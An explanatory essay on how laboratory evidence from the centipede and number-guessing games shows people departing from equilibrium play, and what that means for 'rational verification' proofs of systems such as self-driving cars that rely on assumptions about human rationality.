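# How people depart from equilibrium play in experiments, and what that means for formal verification

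## What verification assumes when a person is one of the players

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. A specification for railway signals might be that two trains never get a green light for the same stretch of track. Once engineers have proved such a statement, it holds in every situation the proof covers, including those no tester thought of.

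Proofs of this kind get harder when the system deals with people. Engineers can inspect a self-driving car's software but not the thinking of the driver in the next lane, so a proof about the two of them has to assume something about what the driver will do. One line of work takes that assumption from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. It assumes that people pursue their goals as well as the situation allows, usually formalized as an equilibrium. Economists and psychologists have tested such assumptions in the laboratory for more than thirty years, mostly by paying volunteers to play small games, and the volunteers often depart from equilibrium.

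A proof's rationality assumption is the condition on human behaviour under which the proof holds. If people violate this assumption, the proof gives no information about what happens.

### A merging game

In game theory, a game consists of players, each player's available strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that specifies what the player does in every situation that could come up. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, and it need not be money.

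Suppose a self-driving car is in a lane that is about to end, with a human driver just behind it in the next lane. The car moves first, either waiting until she has passed or merging in front of her. She sees what it does and then either holds her speed or brakes. If the car merges and she holds her speed, they collide. Her strategy must include a response to each of the car's two moves, so she has four possible strategies. The table shows invented payoffs, with the car's first in each cell and the driver's second.

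| Driver's plan | Car waits | Car merges |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive: hold speed if the car waits, brake if it merges | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Stubborn: hold speed either way | 1, 3 | −10, −10 |
| Cautious: brake either way | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Perverse: brake if the car waits, hold speed if it merges | 1, 2 | −10, −10 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others do. Against a car that merges, the driver's best responses are the attentive and cautious plans, each with a payoff of 2. Against a car that waits, the best responses are the attentive and stubborn plans, each with a payoff of 3.

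An action is dominated if some other available strategy does better whatever the other players do. The perverse plan is dominated because the attentive plan has a higher payoff in both columns. The stubborn plan looks reckless but is not dominated. Against a waiting car, it has the same payoff as the attentive plan because its bad instruction is never carried out.

Iterated dominance repeats the deletion, each time removing any plans that the previous round left dominated, until no dominated plans remain. Each round adds a layer of belief, because a player who deletes a plan in the second round must be confident that the other player deleted dominated plans in the first. In the merging game the procedure stops early. Once the perverse plan is gone, neither of the car's moves is dominated, because merging is better against an attentive driver and waiting is better against a stubborn one.

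A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The merging game has three equilibria, leaving aside strategies that involve randomising. In two of them the car merges, and the driver is either attentive or cautious. In the third, the car waits and the driver is stubborn. This is an equilibrium because the car would crash if it merged, and the driver already has her best possible payoff.

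That third equilibrium rests on the driver's plan to ram a merging car, which she would have no reason to carry out if the car did merge. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat and exclude it by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. After a merge, the driver gets 2 from braking and −10 from holding speed, which rules out the stubborn plan. If the car waits, she gets 2 from braking and 3 from holding speed, which rules out the cautious plan. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the car merges and the driver is attentive.

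A player's security level is the highest payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. The car's is 1, which it gets by waiting. The driver's is 2, which both the attentive and cautious plans guarantee.

### From model checking to rational verification

Model checking is the most successful automated method of verification. Engineers describe the system as a finite graph whose points are states and whose arrows are possible steps. Where several arrows leave a state, the system or something in its environment has a choice. The engineers write the specification in a temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", so that "always no collision" becomes a formula. A program then determines whether every path through the graph satisfies the formula. If a path does not, the program usually outputs it as a counterexample.

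If a car's software always merges, the model allows the human driver either to brake or to hold her speed just after the merge. Holding speed ends in a collision, so the check fails. This form of model checking assumes the worst case, in which the human may take any available action, so the specification must hold for all of them.

Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, argued that this check leaves out the participants' goals, which matter. Their example is sniping on eBay, where bidders wait until the last moments of an auction to bid. A graph of every possible bid includes sniping among many other behaviours, but nobody could predict it without considering what bidders want. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, made the objection more sharply, arguing that whether a property holds on every run of a system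 is irrelevant if some of those runs involve irrational choices.

Both groups therefore use rational verification, which gives each participant a goal and checks the specification only on the runs that a Nash equilibrium could produce. One version of the check requires the specification to hold in at least one equilibrium, and the other requires it to hold in all of them. In the merging game, "always no collision" holds in all three equilibria, but "the car eventually gets into the lane" fails in the one where the car waits for a stubborn driver.

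When one of the players is a machine, its designers know its strategy, and there is no need to assume that the machine is in equilibrium with anybody. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, builds this into the definition. One player, called Leader, is the system under verification, and its strategy is fixed in advance. Write σ for a full set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and μᵢ for player i's payoff. Then σ is a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium if, for every player i other than Leader and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

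μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ μᵢ(σ).

In words, no player other than Leader can gain by changing strategy alone, and whether Leader could gain does not matter. A Leader-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium satisfies the same condition after every possible history of play. The inputs to the verification problem are a game, a finite description of Leader's strategy and a threshold t that encodes the specification. The strategy passes if Leader's payoff exceeds t in every Leader-fixed equilibrium. For the merging car, t = 1 works, because the car gets more than 1 only if it enters the lane without a collision.

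To carry out the check, Brice merges the machine's controller into the graph of the game, which leaves Leader with no decisions to make, and then examines every equilibrium of the enlarged game. If the description of the controller leaves several options open, as an unfinished design would, an additional player called Demon picks among them. Demon's payoff is always zero, so every choice is rational for it, and the check has to succeed for all of its choices. The check therefore covers the worst case among the machine's open options, but it assumes that the people play rationally.

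Rational verification takes more computation than a worst-case check. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) compares the two for specifications in linear temporal logic, the most common notation. Ordinary model checking needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The main problems of rational verification are complete for doubly exponential time, which means that the running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n, although restricting the specifications and goals reduces it a great deal. Rational verification also supports a weaker conclusion than a worst-case check, but it can approve systems that a worst-case check would reject.

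### Why anyone would want the weaker guarantee

Brice compares a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift must eventually reach every floor whose button has been pressed. A malfunction in a hospital can do serious harm, so it is reasonable to demand that the lift meet this specification even while a mischievous child keeps pressing button 1. The car must not kill anyone and should, if possible, reach its destination. If its designers have to allow for all other drivers conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car in the garage.

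In the merging game, a car that always waits never collides, whatever the driver does, but it also never gets into the lane. The car's security level is exactly 1, so no strategy passes a worst-case check for a payoff above 1. To approve a car that merges, the designers have to assume something about the driver.

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) add a practical argument in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*. To include a human user in a formal model, an engineer would ordinarily have to describe how that user behaves, which is difficult and perhaps impossible. Describing what the user is trying to achieve may be easier. Brice and colleagues also point out that a system usually has to be correct only when those around it act in line with their own objectives.

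Goals do seem easier to describe than behaviour. For example, it is much easier to write down that drivers dislike collisions than to model how a driver scans her mirrors. But predicting what people will do also requires a rule for getting from goals to actions. Rational verification uses equilibrium as that rule, so the difficulty of describing behaviour remains, now as part of the rationality assumption.

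Wooldridge and colleagues wrote about software agents that act on preferences their owners have delegated to them. An owner can program such an agent to compute a best response, and an engineer can check whether it does. The rationality assumption is therefore at least partly a design requirement for software, whereas for people it is a claim about behavior that can be false.

### What one mistake does to the proof

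Here is a complete proof by rational verification that the merging car is safe. The car's strategy is fixed at merging. The driver is the only other player, so a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium is a best response by her. The attentive and cautious plans give her a payoff of 2 against a merging car, and the stubborn and perverse plans give her −10. Her best responses are therefore the attentive and cautious plans, and she brakes under both. The car's payoff is 3, above the threshold of 1, and there is no collision.

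Now suppose that the driver glances at her phone as the car pulls out and holds her speed for one second too long, and they collide. The proof is still correct, but it depends on the rationality assumption. It showed that there is no collision if the driver best-responds. She did not, so the theorem implies nothing about whether they would collide.

Brice describes an extreme case of the same logic. In one class of games, where players receive their long-run average reward, a subgame-perfect equilibrium sometimes does not exist. Brice gives an example in which Leader always receives 0, and yet its strategy passes the check for a payoff above 1. It passes because there is no rational response to test it against. (The thesis repairs the definition by testing against responses that are as close to rational as the game permits.)

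A driver can also break the assumption without any lapse of attention or judgement. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know for an equilibrium to follow. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. The last condition is demanding. Suppose the driver believes that self-driving cars always wait. The stubborn plan is then a best response, since it gives her a payoff of 3 and she never expects to face a merging car. If this car merges and she has stopped watching for it, they collide, even though the car worked as designed and she chose sensibly given her beliefs. Assuming Nash equilibrium therefore partly means assuming something about what people know of the machine. It also means assuming that the model has their payoffs right,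 so the theorem does not cover a driver who cares more about not giving way than the model allows for, even if she pursues her own goals well.

How much a departure matters depends on the kind of guarantee. Suppose the driver fails to brake with probability p. Merging then gives the car an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p, which exceeds the payoff of 1 from waiting as long as p is below 2/13, about 15%. Merging therefore remains the better strategy on average even with fairly careless drivers, but any p above zero violates a guarantee that there will never be a collision.

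### The assumptions, from weakest to strongest

The table applies five rationality assumptions to a merging car, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Each assumption excludes at least as much behaviour as the one before it, which makes specifications easier to prove but means the proofs apply to fewer real people.

| Rationality assumption | What it requires of the driver | Plans it leaves open | Does the proof go through? |
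|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour (worst-case) | Nothing | All four | No |
| No dominated actions | Avoid a plan that is worse than another whatever the car does | Attentive, stubborn, cautious | No |
| Iterated dominance | Also count on the car to avoid dominated actions, and so on, layer by layer | Attentive, stubborn, cautious | No |
| Nash equilibrium | Best-respond to what the car actually does | Attentive, cautious | Yes |
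| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Best-respond at every point, including points that play never reaches | Attentive | Yes |

A proof that works at one level also works at every level below it in the table, because there is less behaviour to check. Designers should therefore want the highest row where the proof still works. In this game that row is Nash equilibrium, though a game this small makes the stronger assumptions look more reasonable than they would in a larger one. Dominance in the table compares whole plans made before the car moves, but once the car has merged, the driver has only one decision left, and holding speed is clearly worse than braking. The differences between the assumptions matter more when a person's best action depends on what others will do later and on what they expect of her.

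Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the most demanding of the five, and theorists disagree about what would justify it. The natural candidate is common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, papers on games with successive moves have reached apparently contradictory conclusions about what this implies. Aumann concluded that players would reason backwards from the end of the game, while Basu, Bicchieri and Bonanno found the assumption problematic or inconsistent in such games. It is therefore unclear whether even perfectly rational people would play this way.

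Two further assumptions do not fit on the ladder. One is that people respond noisily, with a known precision. They choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a number called the precision (λ) sets how strongly they favour the better ones. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ goes to infinity they approach a best response. Since every action keeps some probability, this assumption can support a claim about how often collisions will happen, but never a claim that none will. If the precision implies that drivers fail to brake once in a thousand merges, a fleet that merges 10,000 times a day should expect about ten collisions a day. That figure is reliable only if the estimate of λ is right for these drivers on this road.

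The other is that play has settled through experience. A driver who meets the same fleet every morning may learn that its cars merge, and start braking for them, without thinking about what the cars' designers expect of her. This is still an equilibrium assumption, but it concerns the history of play and requires much less reasoning from the players. It does not cover initial play, which is how people act when they first face a situation, before they have had any feedback. It also doesn't obviously cover the morning after a software update changes what the cars do.

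## The centipede game: do people reason backwards from the end?

Subgame-perfect equilibrium assumes that people can solve a game by backward induction, which means working out what would happen at the last decision, using that to predict the decision before it, and so on back to the first. Much of the evidence on whether people do this comes from the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

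Two players take turns with two pots of money, one larger than the other. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot for the other player, or pass. After a pass, the pots grow and the other player decides. The game is called the centipede because the original version had 100 moves.

### Four moves, solved from the end

Most later work builds on the experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992). In its four-move version, the pots start at 40 and 10 cents and double with every pass. The table shows the payoffs and the outcomes of 281 games, using figures from *Erratum to: Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015).

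| The game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets | Games that reached this move | Games that ended here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 281 | 20 (7%) |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 261 | 100 (36%) |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 161 | 104 (37%) |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 57 | 43 (15%) |
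| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | – | 14 (5%) |

At move 4 the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. The first player foresees this at move 3, where she gets $1.60 by taking and 80 cents by passing, so she takes. At move 2 he gets 80 cents by taking and 40 cents by passing, so he takes. At move 1 she gets 40 cents by taking and 20 cents by passing, so she takes. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players take at every turn. The game ends at the first move and the players share 50 cents, when they could have shared $8.

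Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2017) explain in *Reasons for cooperating in repeated interactions* that each step back needs another layer of belief. The prediction for move 4 requires only that the second player prefer more money to less. For move 3, the first player must know this. For move 2, the second player must know that the first player knows it, and for move 1, the first player must know that the second player knows that she knows it.

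*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) summarises a difficulty that the game theorist Philip Reny found in this chain of reasoning. At the start, both players can believe that everyone maximises expected payoff and that everyone believes this of everyone else. They cannot both still believe this after the first player passes, because it implied that she would take. The second player then has no firm basis for predicting what she will do at move 3. If he might pass as a result, it can be rational for her to pass at move 1.

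The prediction is the same if we assume only Nash equilibrium instead of subgame-perfect equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game ends at move 1, whereas the merging game had Nash equilibria with different outcomes. If the players expected the game to end at move 3, for example, the second player would get 40 cents by passing at move 2 and 80 cents by taking. Any ending after move 1 gives one player a similar reason to take earlier.

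### How the volunteers played

In seven sessions, 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College played for cash over networked computers, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. Three sessions used the four-move game with the payoffs above, and the others used six moves or higher stakes.

In *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, Westveld and Hoff (2010) reanalysed the three four-move sessions. Each student kept the same role for nine or ten games and never met the same opponent twice, so no one could reward or punish an opponent for an earlier game. The experimenters read the instructions aloud, ran a practice session and corrected a quiz, so everyone knew the payoffs and knew that the others knew them. They did not teach anyone a strategy.

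The first player took the money at the first move in only 7% of the four-move games, and nearly three-quarters of those games ended at move 2 or 3. Of the 281 six-move games, 2 ended at the first move, 18 at the second, 56 at the third, 108 at the fourth, 71 at the fifth and 22 at the sixth, while 4 ran to the end. Higher stakes brought play somewhat closer to equilibrium. EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, a page on an economics teaching site, reports that 15% of high-stakes games ended at the first move. Only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity.

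Westveld and Hoff found that players ended games slightly earlier with practice, by about 0.07 of a move per game played, or a little over half a move across a session. To check that this was not chance, they shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times in ways consistent with the experimental design, and no shuffle produced a trend as steep. The first games were therefore probably further from equilibrium than the averages in the table. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports a replication in which play moved towards the subgame-perfect outcome somewhat faster.

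### Passing paid better than taking

These results look like a failure of reasoning, but the first player's decision to pass was a good one given how second players behaved. Suppose she passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3. In 38.3% of cases the second player takes at move 2 and leaves her with 20 cents. In the other 61.7% she gets $1.60. Her expected payoff is

0.383 × $0.20 + 0.617 × $1.60 = $1.06.

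If she passes at move 3 as well, the second player takes 75.4% of the time at move 4, and her expected payoff is

0.383 × $0.20 + 0.617 × (0.754 × $0.80 + 0.246 × $6.40) = $1.42.

Taking at move 1 would have given the first player 40 cents. The $1.42 is less certain than the $1.06 because it depends heavily on 14 games in which the second player gave up money at the last move. But the comparison at move 1 does not depend on those games. First players who passed at move 1 earned $1.19 on average, counting all their choices at move 3.

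The same calculation works at every move before the last. Write x for what a player gets by taking now. If she passes and her opponent takes, she gets x/2. If he passes too, she can get 4x. With p as the chance that he passes, passing is better on average when

(1 − p)(x/2) + 4px > x,

which simplifies to p > 1/7, or about 14%. In the four-move games, a player who passed at move 1 faced a 62% chance that the opponent would pass too. After a pass at move 2 the chance was 35%, and after a pass at move 3 it was 25%. A player who knew these rates and cared only about money would have passed at each of the first three moves and taken at move 4.

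Rational play in this game can therefore differ from equilibrium play. A player who best-responds to an accurate forecast of what real people do leaves the equilibrium path at the first move, because those people are not playing the equilibrium. These results don't show that people depart this far from equilibrium in every game. Levitt and colleagues point out that McKelvey and Palfrey deliberately chose a setting in which they expected Nash equilibrium to predict behavior as poorly as possible.

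### Altruists, errors and short chains of reasoning

The calculation explains why a player should pass when others do, but not why the others pass. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that players believe there is a small chance of meeting an altruist, whose payoffs differ from the amounts of money in the game. They modelled this as a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs.

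A few altruists are enough to change what selfish players do. Suppose one player in twenty is an altruist who always passes, and everyone knows this. A selfish second player can pass at move 2 in the hope that the first player will mistake him for an altruist and pass again. If too many selfish players do this, a pass is no longer good evidence of altruism, and the first player takes at move 3. In equilibrium, selfish second players pass just often enough that altruists make up one in seven of those who pass, which makes the first player indifferent between taking and passing at move 3. Altruists are 5% of second players, so 35% of second players must pass. This is far above the break-even rate of 14%, so every first player passes at move 1, including the selfish ones. The same result holds as long as altruists make up more than 1/49 of the players, or about 2%.

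With 5% altruists, this equilibrium predicts that nobody takes at move 1, 65% of players take at move 2, and 86% take at each of moves 3 and 4. The volunteers took at rates of 7%, 38%, 65% and 75%. The model captures the rise from move 1 to move 3 but overpredicts taking after move 1. McKelvey and Palfrey also allowed for errors, such as hitting the wrong key, and Engineering & Science reports that the resulting predictions agreed well with the games.

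Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the explanation with a version in which the total amount of money stays constant. The two pots start equal. The first pass moves a quarter of one pot to the other, and each later pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot to the larger. An altruist has no reason to pass, because passing creates no extra money, and anyone who cares about fairness should take at once and accept the equal split. Passing is also a worse gamble for a selfish player than in the original game. If each pot starts at $1, a first player who passes gets 75 cents if her opponent takes next and about $1.44 if he passes and she then takes. To do at least as well as taking the $1, she needs him to pass at least 36% of the time, compared with 14% in the original game.

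More than half of the constant-total games still went beyond the first move, so altruism cannot be the whole explanation. Players then took at a rapidly rising rate, and all the games ended early. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results with quantal response, in which people respond noisily and expect others to do the same. A player may then pass in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. According to Engineering & Science, Palfrey thought that varying skill and a little noise could account for both sets of experiments without any altruists.

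In the original four-move data, however, McKelvey and Palfrey found that noise and altruists together fit better than noise alone. Their noise-only model, with one precision for everybody, predicts that 25% of first players take at move 1, but only 7% did. Adding altruists, at a fitted share of 4%, lowers the prediction to 9%. It also improves the log-likelihood from −424.9 to −402.5 (values closer to zero mean a better fit). Westveld and Hoff dropped the altruists and let precision differ between the two roles and change with experience. Their model fits slightly better still, after a penalty for extra parameters. They also found large differences between individual players, which a single precision cannot represent.

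So the constant-total games rule out altruism as a complete explanation, but it may still contribute when players can gain from cooperating. Pulford and colleagues found evidence that altruism, or something close to it, does contribute. They compared several closely matched centipede games and concluded that a motive to maximise the pair's joint payoff could explain passing, but a motive to beat the other player by the largest possible margin could not. That second motive would in principle give people a reason to pass in a constant-total game.

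Another possibility, called a level-k account, is that players reason backwards for only a step or two. Someone who expects an opponent to choose at random should pass, since a 50% chance of another pass is far above the 14% needed to make passing worthwhile. Someone who reasons one step further should take just before that person would. In the four-move game, the first player takes at move 1 only after four such steps. Levitt and colleagues cite work by Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa in which the level-k account predicted individual behaviour in centipede games consistently well.

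Simple confusion is a less convincing explanation. Pulford and colleagues say they would pass until at least the seventh move of an eight-move game if they played each other, although they all understand the argument for taking at once. They also quote Reinhard Selten, who developed subgame-perfect equilibrium, on a closely related game. Selten had never met anyone who said they would follow backward induction in that game, and he thought mathematically trained people accepted the logic but refused to act on it.

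Explanations based on mistaken or limited predictions cannot account for passing at the last move. The second player has nothing to predict there, because the game ends whatever he does. Yet in 14 of the 57 games that got that far, he passed and gave up half his money. He either wanted the other player to have it or made a mistake.

### The dispute over chess players

If people pass because they cannot reason backwards, those who reason backwards for a living should pass less often. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game against each other, and 69% took at the first move. All 26 Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, did so.

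Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran laboratory sessions in which each participant played ten games against changing opponents. Chess players facing other chess players converged quickly on the equilibrium, while students facing students did not. Students took at once about ten times as often when they played against chess players as when they played against other students. Chess players took at once less often when their opponents were students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and their assessment of the opponent's rationality, and not on altruism or other social preferences. The students' results support the part about assessing opponents, since students changed their play against people they expected to reason backwards.

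Levitt and colleagues tried to repeat the field experiment and got almost the opposite result. They recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments in 2008 and put the members of each pair in separate rooms to send their moves by instant message. The game had six moves. Taking at move 1 paid the first player $4 and the second $1. If nobody took, the players received $256 and $64 respectively.

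Four of the 102 games (3.9%) ended at the first move. None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first took the money. First players who passed earned $44.85 on average, more than ten times what they would have received by taking. Of the 19 second players who reached the last move, 7 passed and received $64 instead of $128.

The same participants also played Race to 100, which tested backward induction without involving trust or generosity. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10 while the other gets nothing. If they can add any whole number from 1 to 9, a player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must leave a total between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. If they can add any whole number from 1 to 10, the winning totals are 89, 78, 67 and so on down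 to 1, so the first player can always win. A player who knows this doesn't need to guess what the opponent will do.

In 57% of the games in the easier version, with numbers up to 9, one of the chess players reached 10 and played perfectly from there. In the version with numbers up to 10, only 13% of games were solved perfectly from the first move. Skill at one kind of backward induction therefore carried over poorly even to a close variant, which weakens the idea that chess expertise makes people good at backward induction in general.

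Skill in the race games was also unrelated to taking early in the centipede game. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed at move 1. Over the whole game, the perfect players passed nearly 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as the players who had shown no skill in the races. Ten first movers are too few to be conclusive, but another 17 who had done well without being perfect also passed at move 1. Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that Race to 100 is not a pure test of backward reasoning, because players can find the winning totals by thinking back through their own moves without solving for the opponent's best move. Still, the result makes it hard to read passing as a sign that a player cannot reason backwards.

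It is unclear why the two field experiments came out so differently. The race games do not seem to be responsible, because only 1.9% of the pairs who played the centipede game before either race ended it at the first move. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that they faced other chess players, whereas those in the later experiment probably assumed it from the setting. This difference could matter, because the type of opponent strongly affected play in the laboratory, but it seems a small one to explain a fall from 69% to 4%.

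Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating. Players reported agreeing on draws in advance when it suited them both, and arranging to split prize money 60–40 to reduce their risk. One Grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy but trusted his opponent as a friend, and his game ran to the end. This explains why the American players passed, but it would explain the difference from the earlier experiment only if the players there were less used to cooperating.

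Differing expectations could produce both results without any difference in ability. The payoffs in Levitt and colleagues' game double in the same way as in the four-move game, so the break-even rate is again 1/7. A first player who cares only about money should therefore pass at move 1 unless more than six in seven second players would take at move 2. In their sample only 10% took at move 2, so passing was clearly right. Players who reasoned equally well but expected each other to take would be right to take.

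### What this does to a proof

In every Nash equilibrium of the four-move game, the second player never gets to make a decision, so rational verification would approve this as a specification. The specification was false in 261 of the 281 games. This one is trivial, but an engineer could use the same reasoning to prove that a system never enters a dangerous state, on the grounds that some person would have ended the interaction earlier.

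Such a proof depends on what people would do at points the game is never supposed to reach. The first player is supposed to take at move 1 because the second player would otherwise take at move 2. But 93% of first players passed, and second players then took only 38% of the time. A proof that relies on deterrence can fail in the same two ways. People may do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and if another person has to carry out the threat, that person may not do it.

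Predictions from backward reasoning are much less reliable when the argument takes more steps. Ruling out the driver's threat to ram the car in the merging game takes one step and no assumptions about her beliefs about anyone else. The second player's decision at move 4 is similar, and 75% chose the larger payoff there. Predicting the first player's decision at move 1 takes four steps, and that prediction was right 7% of the time. An engineer can't use either rate to estimate how often drivers will brake, since a collision is far worse than losing $1.60. But the chess players who gave up $64 at the last move are a reason not to assume that higher stakes bring the failure rate to zero.

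Fixing the machine's strategy, as Brice does, shortens the chain of reasoning. If a person knows that the machine plays second and takes at every opportunity, she only has to compare the 40 cents she gets by taking with the 20 cents she gets by passing. She doesn't need to think about what the machine believes. But if she expects the machine to behave like the students in these experiments, she will reasonably pass. The machine then has to act in a state that the equilibrium proof did not cover, so its designers would need to check the specification there separately, for every action the person could take next.

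## The number-guessing game: how many steps do people reason?

In the centipede game, it is hard to tell a short chain of reasoning from generosity, because passing increases the total amount of money. The number-guessing game mostly avoids this problem because the prize is fixed. Everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists also call the game a beauty contest, after the newspaper competitions John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers tried to pick the face that the competitors as a group would like best.

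### Counting down from 100

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. A guess of 66.7 is therefore always closer to the target than a guess of 80. But both guesses may lose to another player's, so 80 is only weakly dominated, meaning that some other action never has a lower payoff and sometimes has a higher one.

If everyone avoids numbers above 66.7, the average cannot exceed 66.7, and the target cannot exceed 44.4. Each round of deletion multiplies the highest remaining number by two-thirds, so after n rounds it is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ.

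| Rounds of deletion | Highest guess left | What a player must believe to go this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | Nothing about the others |
| 2 | 44.4 | The others are rational |
| 3 | 29.6 | The others are rational and believe that everyone else is |
| 4 | 19.8 | The same, with one more layer of belief |
| 12 | 0.8 | The same, with eleven layers of belief in all |
| No limit | 0 | Common knowledge of rationality |

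Only 0 survives every round. It is also the only Nash equilibrium, because in any other outcome the player with the highest guess could improve their chances by lowering it.

### First guesses

For *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 people each, seated far apart in a classroom. The target was two-thirds of the average in four sessions, half the average in three, and four-thirds of the average in the other three. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13.

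In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, the median guess was 33 and the mean 36.7. With a target of half the average, the median was 17 and the mean 27.1. Nobody in these seven sessions guessed 0, and only 6% guessed below 10. In the two-thirds sessions, 10% of guesses were weakly dominated (above 67), as were 6% in the half sessions (above 50).

The median first guess in the two-thirds sessions was 33, but three rounds of deletion leave only numbers up to 29.6. A proof that assumes people go through three rounds would therefore exclude at least half of those guesses.

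The guesses also clustered around a few numbers. When the target was two-thirds of the average, these were 33, which is two-thirds of 50, and 22, which is two-thirds of 33. When the target was half the average, they were 25 and 12.5. Almost half of the guesses lay close to these numbers, and few lay between them. Nagel concluded that most people start from 50, the average they would expect if everyone guessed at random, and then work out a best response once or twice. Level-k models are based on this idea.

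A player who does this may not be deleting dominated guesses. A guess of 33 survives two rounds of iterated dominance, but it is also the best response to people who guess at random, so a player who chooses it may believe that the others are not rational. The sessions with a target of four-thirds of the average help to separate iterated dominance from step-by-step reasoning that starts at 50. The target in those sessions can be above 100, so iterated dominance deletes no guesses. Guesses still gathered around 67 and 89, which are one and two steps up from 50.

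As in the centipede game, equilibrium play would have been a mistake. The winning target in the two-thirds sessions averaged about 25, and roughly a quarter of the players guessed close to that, so someone who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to them.

### Guesses fell, but reasoning did not get deeper

After each round, the players saw all the guesses, the average and the target. By the fourth round, the median guess in the two-thirds sessions had fallen from 28–35 to 3–10. With a target of half the average, more than half of the fourth-round guesses were below 1, but only 3 of the 48 players chose exactly 0.

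Players' starting point fell from round to round, but Nagel found little sign that they had learned to reason through more steps. She counted steps down from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and the most common guess was usually still about two steps down. In one two-thirds session, for example, the first-round average was 37.7. Two steps down from that is 16.8, and the median guess in round two was 17. The round-two average was 20.2. Two steps down from that is 9.0, and the median guess in round three was 9.

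Nagel explained the changes with a simpler rule, in which players adjust in the direction that would have done better in the previous round. About 73% of the adjustments fitted this rule. Following it brings people near equilibrium even if they don't understand why 0 is the equilibrium, so the rule gives no reason to expect the same people to play the equilibrium in a new game.

Play reached equilibrium faster when the best response stayed the same. With a target of four-thirds of the average, 100 was the best guess from the second round onwards, and 68% of players chose it in the fourth round. In the other sessions, the target kept moving towards 0.

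Even experienced groups had outliers. In one session with a target of half the average, the median guess fell from 3.3 to 0.57 between the third and fourth rounds, while the mean rose from 3.8 to 13.0. Most guesses were almost at equilibrium, but a few high ones raised the target well above it.

### Newspaper readers with a week to think

The students had only a few minutes to choose and little to win. Newspaper contests tested whether more time and larger prizes would change the results. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed contests that ran in 1997 in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. About 7,900 people entered, and they had between one and two weeks to choose. The prizes were a pair of transatlantic air tickets, $800 and $600, respectively.

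The average guesses were 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1, lower than the students' but still far from 0. The most popular numbers in all three contests were about 33, about 22, and 0 or 1. The *Financial Times* had fewer guesses above 50 than the others, perhaps because its instructions included an example in which 20 won. *Expansión* asked for numbers from 1 to 100, so twelve rounds of deletion would reach the equilibrium of 1, whereas a range that starts at 0 needs infinitely many. This made no noticeable difference, presumably because hardly anyone reasoned through that many steps.

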